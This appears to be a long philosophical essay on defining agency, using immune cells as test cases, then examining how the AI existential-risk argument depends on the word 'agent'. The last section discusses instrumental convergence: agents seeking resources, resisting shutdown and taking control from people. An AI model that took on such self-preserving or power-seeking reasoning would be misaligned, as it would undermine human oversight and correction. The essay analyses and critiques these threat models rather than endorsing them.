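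The neutrophil is a more awkward case for Burge, who thinks that a paramecium acts when it eats. Presumably an amoeba also acts when it crawls after a bacterium and swallows it. The neutrophil does much the same thing in much the same way, but Burge requires behaviour by a whole organism, and the neutrophil is part of one. Two cells could therefore move alike, from similar internal causes, and only one of them would be acting. This is hard to reconcile with Frankfurt's idea that actions differ from other movements in themselves, at the time they occur. A defender of Burge could correctly reply that the neutrophil's movement belongs to a larger process and the amoeba's does not, but that difference lies in the cell's surroundings rather than in the movement itself.

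### Self-maintenance

Barandiaran and colleagues list the immune system among an organism's levels of autonomy, which suggests that it could itself be an agent. But they require an agent's behaviour to come from the system as a whole. And if a subsystem regulates something by a fixed norm, whatever state the agent is in, they treat it as an outside constraint on the agent. These two points suggest that the immune system is at best a component of an agent.

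Their formal definition does not settle the matter, because its result depends on the timescale. It assigns to the environment any process that an autonomous system needs but that does not need the system in return. Immune cells need the heart to pump blood. The heart would beat for an afternoon without immune cells, so over an afternoon it belongs to the immune system's environment. Over a year without them, the animal would probably die of an infection, and its heart would stop. On that timescale, the heart and nearly every other organ belong to the same network as the immune cells, which makes the whole animal the autonomous system.

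In the 1970s Niels Jerne proposed that antibodies bind to one another as well as to microbes, forming a network that is active even without an infection. Francisco Varela, who had introduced the idea of autonomy, helped to develop this theory, in which the antibodies' interactions continually maintain an immune "self". Such a network would give the immune system a firmer identity of its own and make it look much more like an autonomous system. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that immunologists have mostly not kept Jerne's specific mechanisms as an explanation of how immune cells react, so the best case for an autonomous immune system rests on a theory with limited support.

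Pradeu argues that the immune system helps to determine what belongs to an organism by accepting some things and rejecting others. On this view, gut bacteria that it tolerates are part of the animal, and a tumour or infection that provokes it is a break in the animal's unity. The immune system is then one of the main ways an animal meets the individuality condition, which is a reason to treat it as part of what makes the animal an agent rather than as a second agent inside it. The boundary it draws is not always sharp. In pregnancy, the standard example, philosophers can cite the mother's tolerance of the fetus as evidence of one individual, or her immune system's response to it as evidence of two.

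The neutrophil does not meet this definition either. A bacterium that swims towards sugar gets the energy to rebuild itself, but a neutrophil gets nothing comparable from catching a bacterium and often dies soon afterwards. The chase helps maintain the animal, so it is adaptive for the animal but hardly for the cell.

### Prediction

Under Dennett's definition, the immune system is an agent if we can predict it better by attributing a goal to it. If we say its goal is to rid the body of foreign material, we correctly predict that a patient will reject a stranger's kidney and that a second infection will meet a faster response. But we wrongly predict an attack on gut bacteria and fail to predict type 1 diabetes. We could change the goal to removing whatever causes damage, or whatever has changed abruptly, which would bring it closer to the theories of Matzinger or of Pradeu and Carosella.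 But we can also state these theories as rules that don't mention a goal, such as that the immune system responds to signs of damage or to abrupt change. If such a rule predicts the same things, attributing a goal does little to improve our predictions.

Assuming that the immune system has a goal is most useful for predicting how a response will develop over weeks. Someone who knows nothing about B cells, but assumes that the system is trying to bind an antigen more tightly, will correctly expect the antibodies to improve, though she will be worse at predicting which mutations produce the improvement. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* compared 1,275 possible changes to a mouse antibody with the changes that accumulated in germinal centres. Two factors helped to predict how common a change became: how much it improved binding and how readily that part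 of the gene mutates. The goal accounts for the effect of binding but not for the effect of mutability, which only the chemistry of DNA explains.

At every scale, there is a strong alternative to explaining a neutrophil's behaviour by a goal. "It is trying to catch the bacterium" predicts the cell's path fairly well, but so does "it crawls towards higher concentrations of a certain chemical". An experimenter could tell them apart by releasing the chemical from an empty pipette. If the cell crawled to the pipette, we could have predicted this directly from the chemical rule, but to predict it from the goal we would also have to assume that the cell had a false belief about where the bacterium was.

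Assuming a goal can also yield good predictions when that goal is bad for the animal. In a patient with type 1 diabetes, we can predict the behavior of some immune cells very well by assuming that their goal is to destroy insulin-producing cells.

### Responding to effects

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would behave differently if its outputs had different effects. Their examples are mice, thermostats and computer programs. Extending the test to immunity gives opposite answers for the two kinds of defence.

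If an experimenter replaces the antigen in a germinal centre with a slightly different one, the antibodies that used to bind best will now bind poorly. Selection will then favour other mutants, and within weeks the germinal centre will be producing different antibodies. Its policy changes because the effects of its outputs, the antibodies, have changed, which is what the test requires.

The test also requires the experimenter to cut the link between an output and its effects, to identify the system's goal. One experiment by Pae and colleagues came close to this, although they were studying mutation. They attached a piece of egg protein to an antibody that delivered it to some of the B cells in a mouse's germinal centres. Those B cells displayed the protein to T cells and received strong signals to divide, regardless of how well their own antibodies bound. They multiplied rapidly, and for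 about two days they stopped accumulating mutations. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, tight binding had mattered only as a means of getting help from T cells, like the position of the mouse on the ice in the cheese example.

If so, the goal that the test identifies is not the animal's health. Pae and colleagues immunised other mice with an antibody from chickens, mixed with an additive that strengthens immune responses. The chicken protein was no threat to the mice, but their germinal centres still mutated and selected B cells in response to it. Because of natural selection, B cells usually get help when there is something worth attacking, but within one animal's lifetime the system adapts to that help whether or not the response benefits the animal.

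Here the population of B cells adapts, rather than any single cell. A B cell mutates at random, and then gets enough help from T cells or dies. It cannot detect a bad mutation and try another. A plasma cell also doesn't change its antibody when a virus changes shape. It keeps making the old one, much as a frozen policy keeps producing the outputs it learned in training.

Innate receptors change in response to their effects only through evolution. If the chemical the neutrophil follows started coming from something harmless, and crawling towards it only did damage, the neutrophil and its replacements would still crawl towards it, just as a bacterium with fixed steering keeps swimming towards a poisonous sugar. By this test, the neutrophil in the film is not an agent during the chase, although it looks more like one than anything else in the immune system does.

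### The verdicts compared

The table gives these results for the neutrophil and the adaptive immune system. Only the self-maintenance row draws on remarks about immunity by the researchers who proposed the definition.

| What the definition requires | Does the neutrophil act when it chases a bacterium? | Does the immune system act when it refines its antibodies? | What the verdict assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
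| A reason for the behaviour | No | No | Immune cells have no beliefs or desires of their own |
| Guidance by the whole animal | No, though a free-living amoeba might | No | The animal, and not the cell, is the relevant whole |
| Behaviour that maintains the system | Hardly, since the chase maintains the animal | Over long periods, only as part of the animal | Dependence over a year counts, and not just over an afternoon |
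| Better prediction from a goal | Barely | Yes for the overall course, less so for particular mutations | No simple rule predicts the overall course as well |
| Responsiveness to the effects of outputs | No | Yes, within weeks | The whole population of B cells is the system |

Much of this disagreement arises because people are asking about different things. Someone who says that the immune system hunts down bacteria may mean that a cell does it, that a population of cells does it, or that an animal does it by means of its cells. A germinal centre adapts although its individual B cells do not, and a neutrophil's chase benefits the animal but not the neutrophil, so evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

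People also disagree about whose goal an immune response serves. The chase serves the animal, refinement secures help for B cells, and an autoimmune attack serves nobody. In a bone-marrow transplant, the donor's marrow gives the patient a new immune system, which sometimes attacks the patient's skin, liver and gut, roughly as it would have attacked foreign tissue in the donor. Whether we call this a malfunction depends on whether we judge it by the patient's survival or by what the cells normally do. Cancer raises the same difficulty, because the immune system can destroy a tumour but can also reshape one in ways that help it grow.

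How flexible each part of the immune system looks also depends on the timescale. A neutrophil changes direction within seconds, a germinal centre changes its antibodies within weeks, and inherited receptors change over many generations. Someone watching for a minute would see flexible behaviour in the neutrophil and no change in the germinal centre. If they watched for a month and kept changing the antigen, they would see the germinal centre keep producing new antibodies while the neutrophil followed the same rule throughout.

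Even if everyone agreed on all of this, some differences would remain. Suppose everyone accepts that, over three weeks, one germinal centre's antibodies come to bind more tightly because tighter binding brings more help from T cells. The germinal centre is still an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test and still not one by Davidson's theory. It is not an agent under autonomy theory either, because it does not keep itself going. Webb and Linterman (2026), in *Highlights of 2025*, a review of recent research, report that the same help from T cells also promotes B cells leaving as memory cells and contributes to the end of the response. The remaining dispute is about which of the germinal centre's properties should count towards agency, since nobody is mistaken about the germinal centre itself.

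### A part, a crowd or a matter of degree

The immune system is part of an animal, but that does not by itself stop it from being an agent. A worker bee is part of a colony and a sailor is part of a crew, and both are agents. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to say that only the whole animal is the agent, but anyone who says this has to explain why the immune system is more like a kidney than like a sailor. They are right about thinking and feeling, since it is misleading to say that parts of an animal think or feel.

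Pradeu's account offers a better explanation of how the immune system differs from a sailor on a ship. The immune system has no boundary apart from the one it helps to maintain around the animal, while a sailor's boundary does not depend on the ship. Bourrat and Barron's test of moving a system to a random place explains the difference less well. Most organs fail the test, but doctors can transplant much of the immune system by dripping marrow cells into a vein, and the cells make their own way to the patient's bones and start to multiply. The cells still need a body to live in, but so does a tapeworm, which is a separate organism.

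Another reply is that the immune system is a collection of small agents. Biologists have compared cells to citizens since Rudolf Virchow wrote of a "cell state" in the nineteenth century, and there is something like rivalry among the cells in germinal centres. Webb and Linterman describe mouse experiments in which B cells with weakly binding antibodies benefited from the T-cell help that cells with stronger binding had attracted. But a B cell in a germinal centre has no strategy that it could revise, and its mutations are random. It is the population that adapts, so the population passes Kenton and colleagues' test and the individual cells do not. The reply works better under autonomy theory, since each cell maintains its own metabolism and membrane. Jørgensen and colleagues' test for collective agents might show whether a simple model of a germinal centre as one rational agent preserves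 the causal relationships among its cells, but applying the test would first require a detailed causal model of the cells.

Finally, the immune system might be an agent to some degree. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) defend a graded view of agency. They attribute goal-directedness to larger structures that direct a thing from outside, and distinguish it from self-direction. Something has more agency the more of these directing structures it contains and the more deeply they are nested. The neutrophil follows a chemical trail outside itself, so on this view the film is better evidence of goal-directedness than of agency. The immune system might have more agency than the neutrophil because it contains cells within germinal centres within lymph nodes.

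Degrees suit this case better than a plain yes or no, and they fit the way the immune response falls between the pupil and the legs in how much of the animal's life it draws on. But "to some degree" is an answer only once we have said which property we are measuring, because different properties give different rankings. A bacterium ranks above a germinal centre in how well it maintains itself, but a bacterium whose steering is fixed by its genes ranks below a germinal centre in how quickly it changes its policy when the policy's effects change.

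## Whether agency needs a single definition

Two people can agree about everything that happens in a germinal centre and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Some philosophers and scientists think such disagreements persist because nobody has found the right definition yet. Others conclude that "agency" refers to several different things, a loose cluster of properties, or a set of capacities that each come in degrees, while a few would rather stop using the word.

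### A definition still to be found

People often cannot define something well until they have a good theory of it. The philosopher Carol Cleland makes this point about life, which has proved as hard to define as agency. Mariscal's entry *Life* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of the alchemists, who called nitric acid "strong water" and a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acids "royal water". They could never have learned what water is by studying how they used the word. Chemists found out by developing atomic theory, which showed that water is H₂O and that the two acids are different substances.

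Atomic theory split the liquids that alchemists called water into different substances, rather than giving one definition that covered them all. A good theory of how systems come to pursue goals might likewise split up agency, separating what a bacterium does from what a person does for a reason.

So far, attempts to improve a definition have tended to drop something other researchers wanted to keep. According to Ohmura and colleagues, McGregor objected in 2016 that Barandiaran and colleagues' definition was hard to state mathematically, and proposed using Dennett's intentional stance instead. Ohmura and colleagues object that McGregor's proposal leaves out the mechanism that starts an action.

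AI safety researchers disagree about whether a much better theory of agency is waiting to be found. Some often say "we are confused about agency", usually to argue for delaying more powerful AI until mathematicians have done more foundational work. The online essay *We are confused about agency* criticises this slogan. It argues that being confused means lacking even the right concepts, whereas statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share many useful ones, such as probability. The essay compares agency to life. Biologists know principles that apply to all or most living things, such as evolution and inheritance through DNA, but they also know that organisms work in very different ways. Agency may be similarly intricate without being confusing. The author is only about 65% confident that the slogan is wrong.

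Critics replied in the comments that the slogan is compatible with having a theory, and that one already exists. In expected utility theory, an ideal agent gives each possible outcome a value, weights the values by probability and chooses the option with the highest average. The critics think this theory has anomalies that are clues to a better one. Physicists before Einstein were also wrong about space and time, even though their equations used both successfully.

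The author thinks expected utility theory works well for ideal agents but sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory of bounded agents, which have limited time and computing power. Different models may suit different aspects of bounded agents. One critic answered that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits are removed, much as relativity gives nearly the same results as Newton's physics at low speeds. The author correctly replied that any such theory should meet this condition, but that this isn't evidence that one exists. Another participant conceded that the argument from anomalies assumes a clean theory of bounded agents exists.

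A different critic pointed out that biologists in 1900 also knew a great deal, but did not know how genes regulate one another and could not have said what they were missing. This is a good reason not to assume that nothing fundamental is missing just because many partial theories succeed, though it gives no reason to think that something is. The two sides differ mostly in what they expect future research to find.

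The essay and its critic also draw different practical conclusions. The essay favors work on narrower problems, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. The critic doubts that anyone can solve such problems without understanding minds more generally, because a mind that can modify itself may not keep the features that researchers have studied.

Even if the critics are right, a better theory of how agents choose might not settle which things are agents. One participant in the discussion says they are confused about how agents work, but not about what an agent is.

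### Several kinds under one name

In *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, Machery (2012) argues that seeking a single definition of life is either impossible or pointless. It is impossible if the goal is to define the everyday concept. On the main psychological accounts, people classify things by comparing them with typical examples or by applying informal theories, and no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will reproduce their judgements.

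The search for a single definition of life is pointless if the goal is to define a scientific concept, because each discipline will want its own. Researchers who try to create living computer programs benefit from a demanding definition, since a program that met it would clearly be alive, while those who study the origin of life need a lenient one that covers the simplest precursors of cells. Machery thinks each discipline may settle its internal disagreements, but sees no way to choose between the resulting definitions.

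The argument applies well to agency. Autonomy theorists want to know what distinguishes organisms from other things, Kenton and colleagues want to detect systems that adapt to the effects of their outputs, and Osoba wants to assign responsibility. No experiment could show that one of these aims is the right one. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) defends a notion of agency suited to human decision-making, but allows that other fields may need different ones. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal from moral agency, so one can ask whether an AI system could be a legal agent without assuming that it is a moral one.

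Machery considers two ways to combine the existing definitions of life into one, and both work badly for agency too. If an agent had to satisfy every definition of agency, the clearest agents would be human adults, whom everyone already counts as agents. If satisfying any one definition were enough, even a thermostat would qualify, and calling something an agent would tell us very little about it. Either combination would also be one more definition competing with the rest.

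Pluralism has more trouble explaining why researchers in different fields learn from one another. Abel and colleagues, who study machine learning, based their four conditions on a definition that Barandiaran and colleagues wrote with organisms in mind. That would be odd if the two groups were studying unrelated things that shared a name. Machery's hope that each discipline will reach internal agreement also looks optimistic here, since philosophers of action have argued about Davidson's theory for more than 60 years.

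### A cluster with no sharp edge

The different notions of agency might overlap because agents typically share several properties, none of which is essential. Species are a useful comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists have struggled to find traits that occur in all the members of a species and in nothing else. Mutation and other evolutionary processes keep disrupting any such pattern. A group can therefore be real and scientifically important without having a sharp boundary.

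One participant in the discussion of the slogan takes this view, describing agents as a cluster of things that learn and plan to reach narrow targets. Another responded with a list of about 20 candidates and asked which were agents. The table shows most of the answers.

| Candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nematode worm, dog, human, ant swarm | Yes |
| Amazon (the company) | Yes |
| Robot arm, rocket that steers itself using a Kalman filter | Yes |
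| The language model Claude, with or without software that lets it act | Yes |
| Humanoid robot | Yes, if its software is any good |
| Thermostat | Very weak agent, or not an agent |
| The United Kingdom | Sometimes useful to treat as an agent |
| Membrane of a bacterium | Probably not useful to treat as an agent |
| Humanity over the last thousand years | Almost never useful to treat as an agent |
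| Evolution by natural selection | No |

The participant gave these verdicts "for fun" and would rather discuss the properties of particular systems, so the verdicts are weak evidence about agency, though they are better evidence of how people classify unfamiliar cases. Some are a plain yes or no, one is about degree, and others are about whether it helps to treat something as an agent. Amazon and the United Kingdom are both large organisations, but the participant calls one an agent and says only that it is sometimes useful to treat the other as one.

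The rocket and the thermostat both use feedback, but the rocket's Kalman filter also keeps a running estimate of something like position or speed from unreliable measurements. The participant may therefore have credited the rocket with representing its situation. The participant firmly rules out evolution, although an evolving lineage seems to pass Kenton and colleagues' test.

Anyone who defines agents as a cluster of similar things needs to specify which similarities matter and how much. A worm resembles a person in having a body to keep alive, while a company resembles a person in making long-term plans, and the cluster view alone doesn't settle which resemblance should count for more. Mariscal raises the same problem for attempts to define life by comparison with typical living things.

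### Seven capacities

In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton propose measuring the similarities separately instead of looking for a canonical definition. They describe each agent by a profile of seven continuously varying capacities, so an agent is a point in a seven-dimensional space. Different types of agent might appear as clusters.

The table describes the capacities and, for each, a choice that someone would have to make before measuring it.

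| Capacity | What the system can do | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detect and represent its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it | Whether a thermostat's sensor represents the temperature or merely changes with it |
| Goal-directedness | Have or acquire goals and use its resources to pursue them | Whether a goal counts if a simpler rule predicts the behaviour equally well |
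| Expectation | Assign expected values to the behaviours open to it | Whether it has to calculate these values or only behave as if it did |
| Decision-making | Select and start a behaviour using those values or other criteria | Whether a fixed threshold is such a criterion |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Form and carry out sequences of actions over time | How long or how flexible a sequence has to be |
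| Learning | Notice when results differ from expectations and revise the expectations | Whether changes during training, or over generations, count |
| Autonomy | Use the other six capacities without outside control | Whether a goal that someone else set is a form of outside control |

Chai and Railton apply this to a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room, periodically checks for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited its profile is. A grain of sand might follow a similar path through the water, but it would not be using information and energy to accomplish anything.

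A profile replaces the vague question of whether something is an agent with several more specific ones. If we know that the larva cannot plan and that the vacuum cleaner can learn a map, we know what to expect from each, whether or not we call them agents. Profiles also address a complaint by the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who says in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that people use definitions to sort things into agents and non-agents when agency is not all-or-none. Henry Potter, who works with Mitchell, thinks the main way to make agency a scientific concept is to learn to measure its different dimensions.

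Sometimes we can also tell from two systems' profiles which has more agency. If one scores at least as high on every capacity and higher on some, nobody who accepts the list can reasonably rank it lower. But most pairs probably can't be ranked this way. If the seven scores were unrelated to one another, the chance that one of two systems was ahead on all seven would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 64. Real capacities tend to go together, so the true figure is probably higher. Still, the vacuum cleaner seems to be ahead of the larva in learning, and the larva may be ahead in autonomy, because nobody gave it its goals. To rank them, we would have to decide how much each capacity matters.

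Even a single capacity can be hard to compare across activities. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that researchers should measure how far an attack reduces an agent's agency, but that it makes no sense to ask whether a doctor has more agency than a lawyer. The answer depends on whether the problem is medical or legal.

The choice of dimensions is also open to dispute. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) uses four: intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation. Fourie's typology distinguishes between moral and legal, individual and collective, and human and non-human agency, and none of these distinctions is on Chai and Railton's list. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a view that emphasises the ability to reflect on one's own desires. A dog may eat whenever it is hungry, while a person can ask why she eats under stress and resolve to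 stop. Chai and Railton include self-reflection among the further capacities of sophisticated agents, but neither of their lists includes self-maintenance, which an autonomy theorist would call the most important dimension.

Chai and Railton call their seven capacities a "functional kind" because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. Unlike a list of similarities, this explains why the capacities might occur together. However, some of the connections are true by definition. Expectation combines representation with goal-directedness, and autonomy is the independent use of the other six. Researchers would therefore learn nothing about the world by finding that systems with expectations also have representations. Finding that systems that learn well also tend to plan well would be evidence that the capacities cluster.

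A profile also does not determine where a system ends or how long to observe it. Abel and colleagues expect both to remain matters of choice, whatever definition of "agency" people adopt.

### Natural kinds and personal identity

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided, not just what people find convenient. Gold is a standard example because all gold has the same atomic structure, which explains its melting point. Some AI safety researchers deny that agency is a natural kind. They see no clear boundary around agents and no single property that every agent has to some extent.

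On one view, agency is like personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit held that a person's identity over time consists only in other facts, chiefly the psychological connections between earlier and later stages of a life. Suppose a machine destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. For Parfit, once we know how the copy's memories, character and body are related to the original's, there is no further fact about whether the copy is the same person. Talk of identity works well in ordinary life, where these relations occur together, but stops working when they don't. Likewise, on this view, "agent" is a useful summary of facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them, but it may mislead us about unfamiliar systems.

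The comparison with personal identity explains why people can agree on all the other facts and still disagree about agency. But Parfit had a fairly definite account of the relation that matters in personal identity, whereas philosophers and scientists who disagree about agency also disagree about which facts the word should summarise. Reducing agency to other facts therefore does not end the dispute.

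One reply is that the standard for natural kinds is too strict. On a looser standard associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category is a natural kind if it is useful in our best scientific account of the world. Agency seems to meet this standard about as well as many other biological concepts do, and few of those have sharp boundaries. An advocate of the stricter view conceded that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either, since people's interests help determine which boundaries seem clear.

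Quine's standard makes the question easier to investigate, but agency could still fail to meet it. If DiFrisco and Gawne are right that biologists can do without the concept, biological agency fails this looser test too. Agency could also pass in one science and fail in another, which would support the pluralists.

### Replacing the word

If "agency" only summarises other properties, people could name those properties instead. Mariscal distinguishes two kinds of proposal to eliminate a concept. The first denies that the thing exists, as when someone says there are no ghosts. The second accepts that the things exist but holds that a single word groups together things that are too different, as when someone wants biologists to replace "life" with "metabolic life" and "evolutionary life". Most proposals to drop "agency" are of the second kind.

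The argument for dropping the word "agency" is that it often adds only ambiguity. Samir Okasha told Quanta Magazine that agency often seems to be only "a fancy synonym" for plasticity, the ability of organisms to respond in different ways to a stimulus. Biologists also already have names for some of agency's supposed effects. When animals start eating a new food, for example, natural selection may begin to favour different traits, which is called behavioural drive. The ambiguity also makes useful argument harder. Ball complains that DiFrisco and Gawne attack claims that not all defenders of biological agency make, which is an easy mistake when the defenders mean different things by "agency".

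Sonia Sultan replies that we can test the hypothesis that agency, in her undemanding sense, is widespread. That doesn't show that she needs the word "agency", because she could test the same hypothesis using the word "self-regulation" instead.

A more serious problem is that the replacements are often no clearer. "Goal-directedness" and "autonomy" also have rival definitions, so a biologist who swaps "agency" for either of them faces the same kind of dispute over the new term. Replacement works best when the new description is specific. An immunologist who reads "the antibodies change within weeks when the antigen changes" learns everything that "the germinal centre is an agent" was meant to convey, and more. Replacement works less well when we want to know who did something. We could not learn from a list of the causes of a ship's sinking whether the officer sank it or a wave threw him against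 the button.

### Research without agreement: life and species

Biologists have made a lot of progress without agreeing on what life is. Mariscal estimates that there are perhaps thousands of competing definitions. NASA defines life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", which might include viruses and exclude mules. Biologists also disagree about how to define species, which are the basic units of biological classification according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*.

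These disagreements do little harm when researchers can describe what they are studying without the disputed word. A virologist can find out how a virus copies itself without deciding whether it is alive. A book excerpt in Quanta Magazine quotes the philosophers Leonardo Bich and Sara Green, who argue that definitions of life are valuable for their effect on research, whether or not everyone accepts them. NASA can use one definition to design a probe while doctors use another to decide when a patient has died. According to the excerpt, other philosophers consider this an intellectual cop-out.

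A working definition can still affect what researchers find. When NASA sent the Viking landers to Mars in the 1970s, it equipped them to look for signs of microbial metabolism. One experiment gave a positive result, but scientists judged it inconclusive because it did not fit the results of the others. The decision to look for metabolism helped determine which instruments NASA sent, although a better definition of life would not have told scientists what had happened in the Martian soil.

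Vague terms can also cause practical problems. Mariscal cites an attempt by Trombley and Cottenie to measure how much ambiguous terms hinder research in community ecology. Legislators write environmental laws in terms of species, so whether biologists count two populations as one species or two may affect what the law protects. In such cases, people may have to choose a definition without waiting for a discovery. After decades of debate, physicians adopted the irreversible loss of all brain function as their working criterion of death. They decided which feature mattered most for their purposes without having discovered what death really was.

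After finding many objects similar to Pluto, astronomers decided in 2006 that "planet" had been covering at least two interesting categories, and they separated dwarf planets from the rest. People who study agency could split their term too, but philosophers, biologists and engineers have no common body to make that decision for all of them.

Disagreement over definitions is also riskier for agency than for life. All known organisms descend from a common ancestor, and metabolism, reproduction and evolution usually occur together, so a biologist who learns that something is alive in one sense can usually guess that it is alive in the others. The properties that people associate with agency occur separately much more often, as they do in the germinal centre. A chess computer, too, chooses good moves without doing anything to stay in existence. Someone who learns only that a system is an agent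 in one sense therefore needs separate evidence before expecting it to behave like an agent in another.

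## How arguments for AI risk depend on the word "agent"

The best-known argument that advanced AI could bring catastrophe relies on the idea of an agent at almost every step. In outline, it runs:

1. Advanced AI systems will be agents.
2. Agents with almost any goal seek resources and resist shutdown.
3. People will find it hard to give AI systems goals that make this behaviour harmless.
4. AI systems are therefore likely enough to take control of the future from people that the risk matters.

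*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out a fuller version of the argument before criticising it ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction). Grace lists three reasons for accepting the first premise. Systems that pursue goals are useful, so companies will want them. Training may produce them even if nobody intends it. And "coherence arguments", which hold that inconsistent preferences leave a system worse off, may imply that a system with some goals will come to pursue them more consistently. The fuller version also requires the systems to be capable enough to succeed, which has little to do with how we define agency.

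If "agent" means one thing in the first premise and another in the second, the conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true.

### Why agents might seek resources

The second premise, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists several such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to build the world's tallest tower can both use more money, and both need to stay alive to make progress.

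A simple calculation shows why this might hold for most goals. Suppose a system can bring about ten final outcomes. One is that it shuts down now, and the other nine are possible only if it keeps running. If we use the same random method to give each outcome a value, shutdown will have the highest value one time in ten. A system that always chooses the outcome with the highest value will therefore avoid shutdown under 90% of these goals. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has proved more general results of this kind for far-sighted agents that choose perfectly.

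The calculation depends on choosing goals at random, which engineers do not do. It also allows exceptions. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing technology would only delay the milk. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time acquiring resources to improve their play. The argument therefore applies only to systems whose goals lie far enough in the future for extra resources to help.

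The argument also requires systems that consider acquiring resources. Chess programs play far better than people, but they don't try to take over other computers to get more computing power, because they search only through moves on a board.

### Three senses of "agent"

The table shows what happens to the argument under a weak, a middling and a strong definition.

| Premise | Weak: it perceives its surroundings and acts on them | Middling: it changes its behaviour when the effects of its outputs change | Strong: it compares many plans by their long-term results and consistently picks the best |
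|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI systems will be agents | True | Probably true | Uncertain |
| Agents with almost any goal seek resources and resist shutdown | False | Does not follow | Plausible for most large-scale goals |
| Suitable goals will be hard to give them | False for simple devices | Often true, but mistakes may stay small | Plausible, and mistakes could be very costly |
| Disaster is likely enough to matter | Does not follow | Does not follow | Follows if the other premises hold and the systems are capable enough |

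The weak definition is roughly Russell and Norvig's, and it makes the first premise true without further argument. But thermostats also meet it and do not resist being unplugged, so a system can be an agent in this sense without resisting shutdown.

The middling definition is close to the one Kenton and colleagues proposed. A germinal centre meets their definition because it changes its antibodies, but it does not search for new kinds of output that would serve it better, such as making the animal eat more. A system can therefore adapt to the effects of its outputs without searching for every possible way to reach a goal.

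*Agent*, an online note by a research group, gives a strong definition. An agent must have a boundary, input and output channels, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism, such as planning, that uses the model and the values to choose actions. The group wants to describe anything that could push the world towards a particular state from many different starting points. The same actions can help in one situation and do harm in another, so such a system would have to find out which situation it was in, and would therefore need some kind of model.

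The group chose this definition partly because it believes these properties are a major source of the danger. That is a sensible way to choose a definition for studying risk. It makes the second premise more plausible, but it makes the first harder to prove, since someone now has to show that advanced AI will have all these parts. The argument as a whole is therefore no easier to prove. The group also allows for approximate agents, whose parts may be mixed together, and it is unclear how far a system can fall short of the ideal before the second premise stops applying to it.

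Other words in the argument may also change meaning. *is the argument that ai is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion, argues that "intelligence" has two meanings in the case for AI risk. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control assumes general intelligence, while the claim that intelligence is compatible with any final goal assumes only skill at finding means to an end.

### Testing Grace's objection

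Grace raises this problem about "goal-directedness". Commercial demand, training and coherence may each favour some form of it, but not necessarily the form that would make a system try to control everything. One precise form is utility maximisation, which is always doing whatever scores highest on a measure of value, given the system's beliefs. A utility maximiser often has reason to control anything that could affect its score. In Grace's example, a person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes, but they become rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

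No physical system can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations would take too long. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a maximiser, and counts people as pseudo-agents at best. She describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through one that also controls the windows, to a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees.

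Grace thinks many useful systems could stay well short of that end. For example, a household robot might run on a huge number of fixed rules, such as "move north whenever you are in the hallway". It could tidy the house reliably without looking for new ways to do so, and nothing in its design would push it to become a more consistent agent.

The objection identifies a real gap, because evidence that companies want robots that tidy houses is not evidence that they will build utility maximisers. But the argument may not need utility maximisers, since people save money, avoid death and compete for land without being maximisers. Grace concedes that people seem similar enough to maximisers to be alarming. Someone could therefore restate both premises to be about systems roughly as goal-directed as an ambitious person. The first premise would then be easier to defend, and the second would still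 be plausible.

The example of the household robot is also less convincing when applied to more varied work. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a house can occur in more than a billion combinations, so nobody could write a separate rule for each. A designer could ignore most of them, but a system that ran a company would keep meeting situations its rules did not cover. It would do better in those situations if it could compare the likely results of different actions.

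Grace replies that buyers also have reasons to avoid very goal-directed systems. If maximisers do great damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, milder versions will cause their owners smaller problems of the same kind. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace therefore expects the market to favour a moderate level of agency, though probably a higher one than is best for society, because buyers don't bear all of the harm. This is a good reason to doubt that demand will push AI all the way to maximisation, but it gives little assurance that demand will stop at a safe level.

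Jenner and Treutlein's *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022) argues that existing work already deals with Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Restating the argument does help with the shift in meaning, but it doesn't answer Grace's further point about quantity. We can't tell whether the pressures towards goal-directedness are strong enough to lead to disaster without estimating both how strong they are and how much goal-directedness disaster requires.

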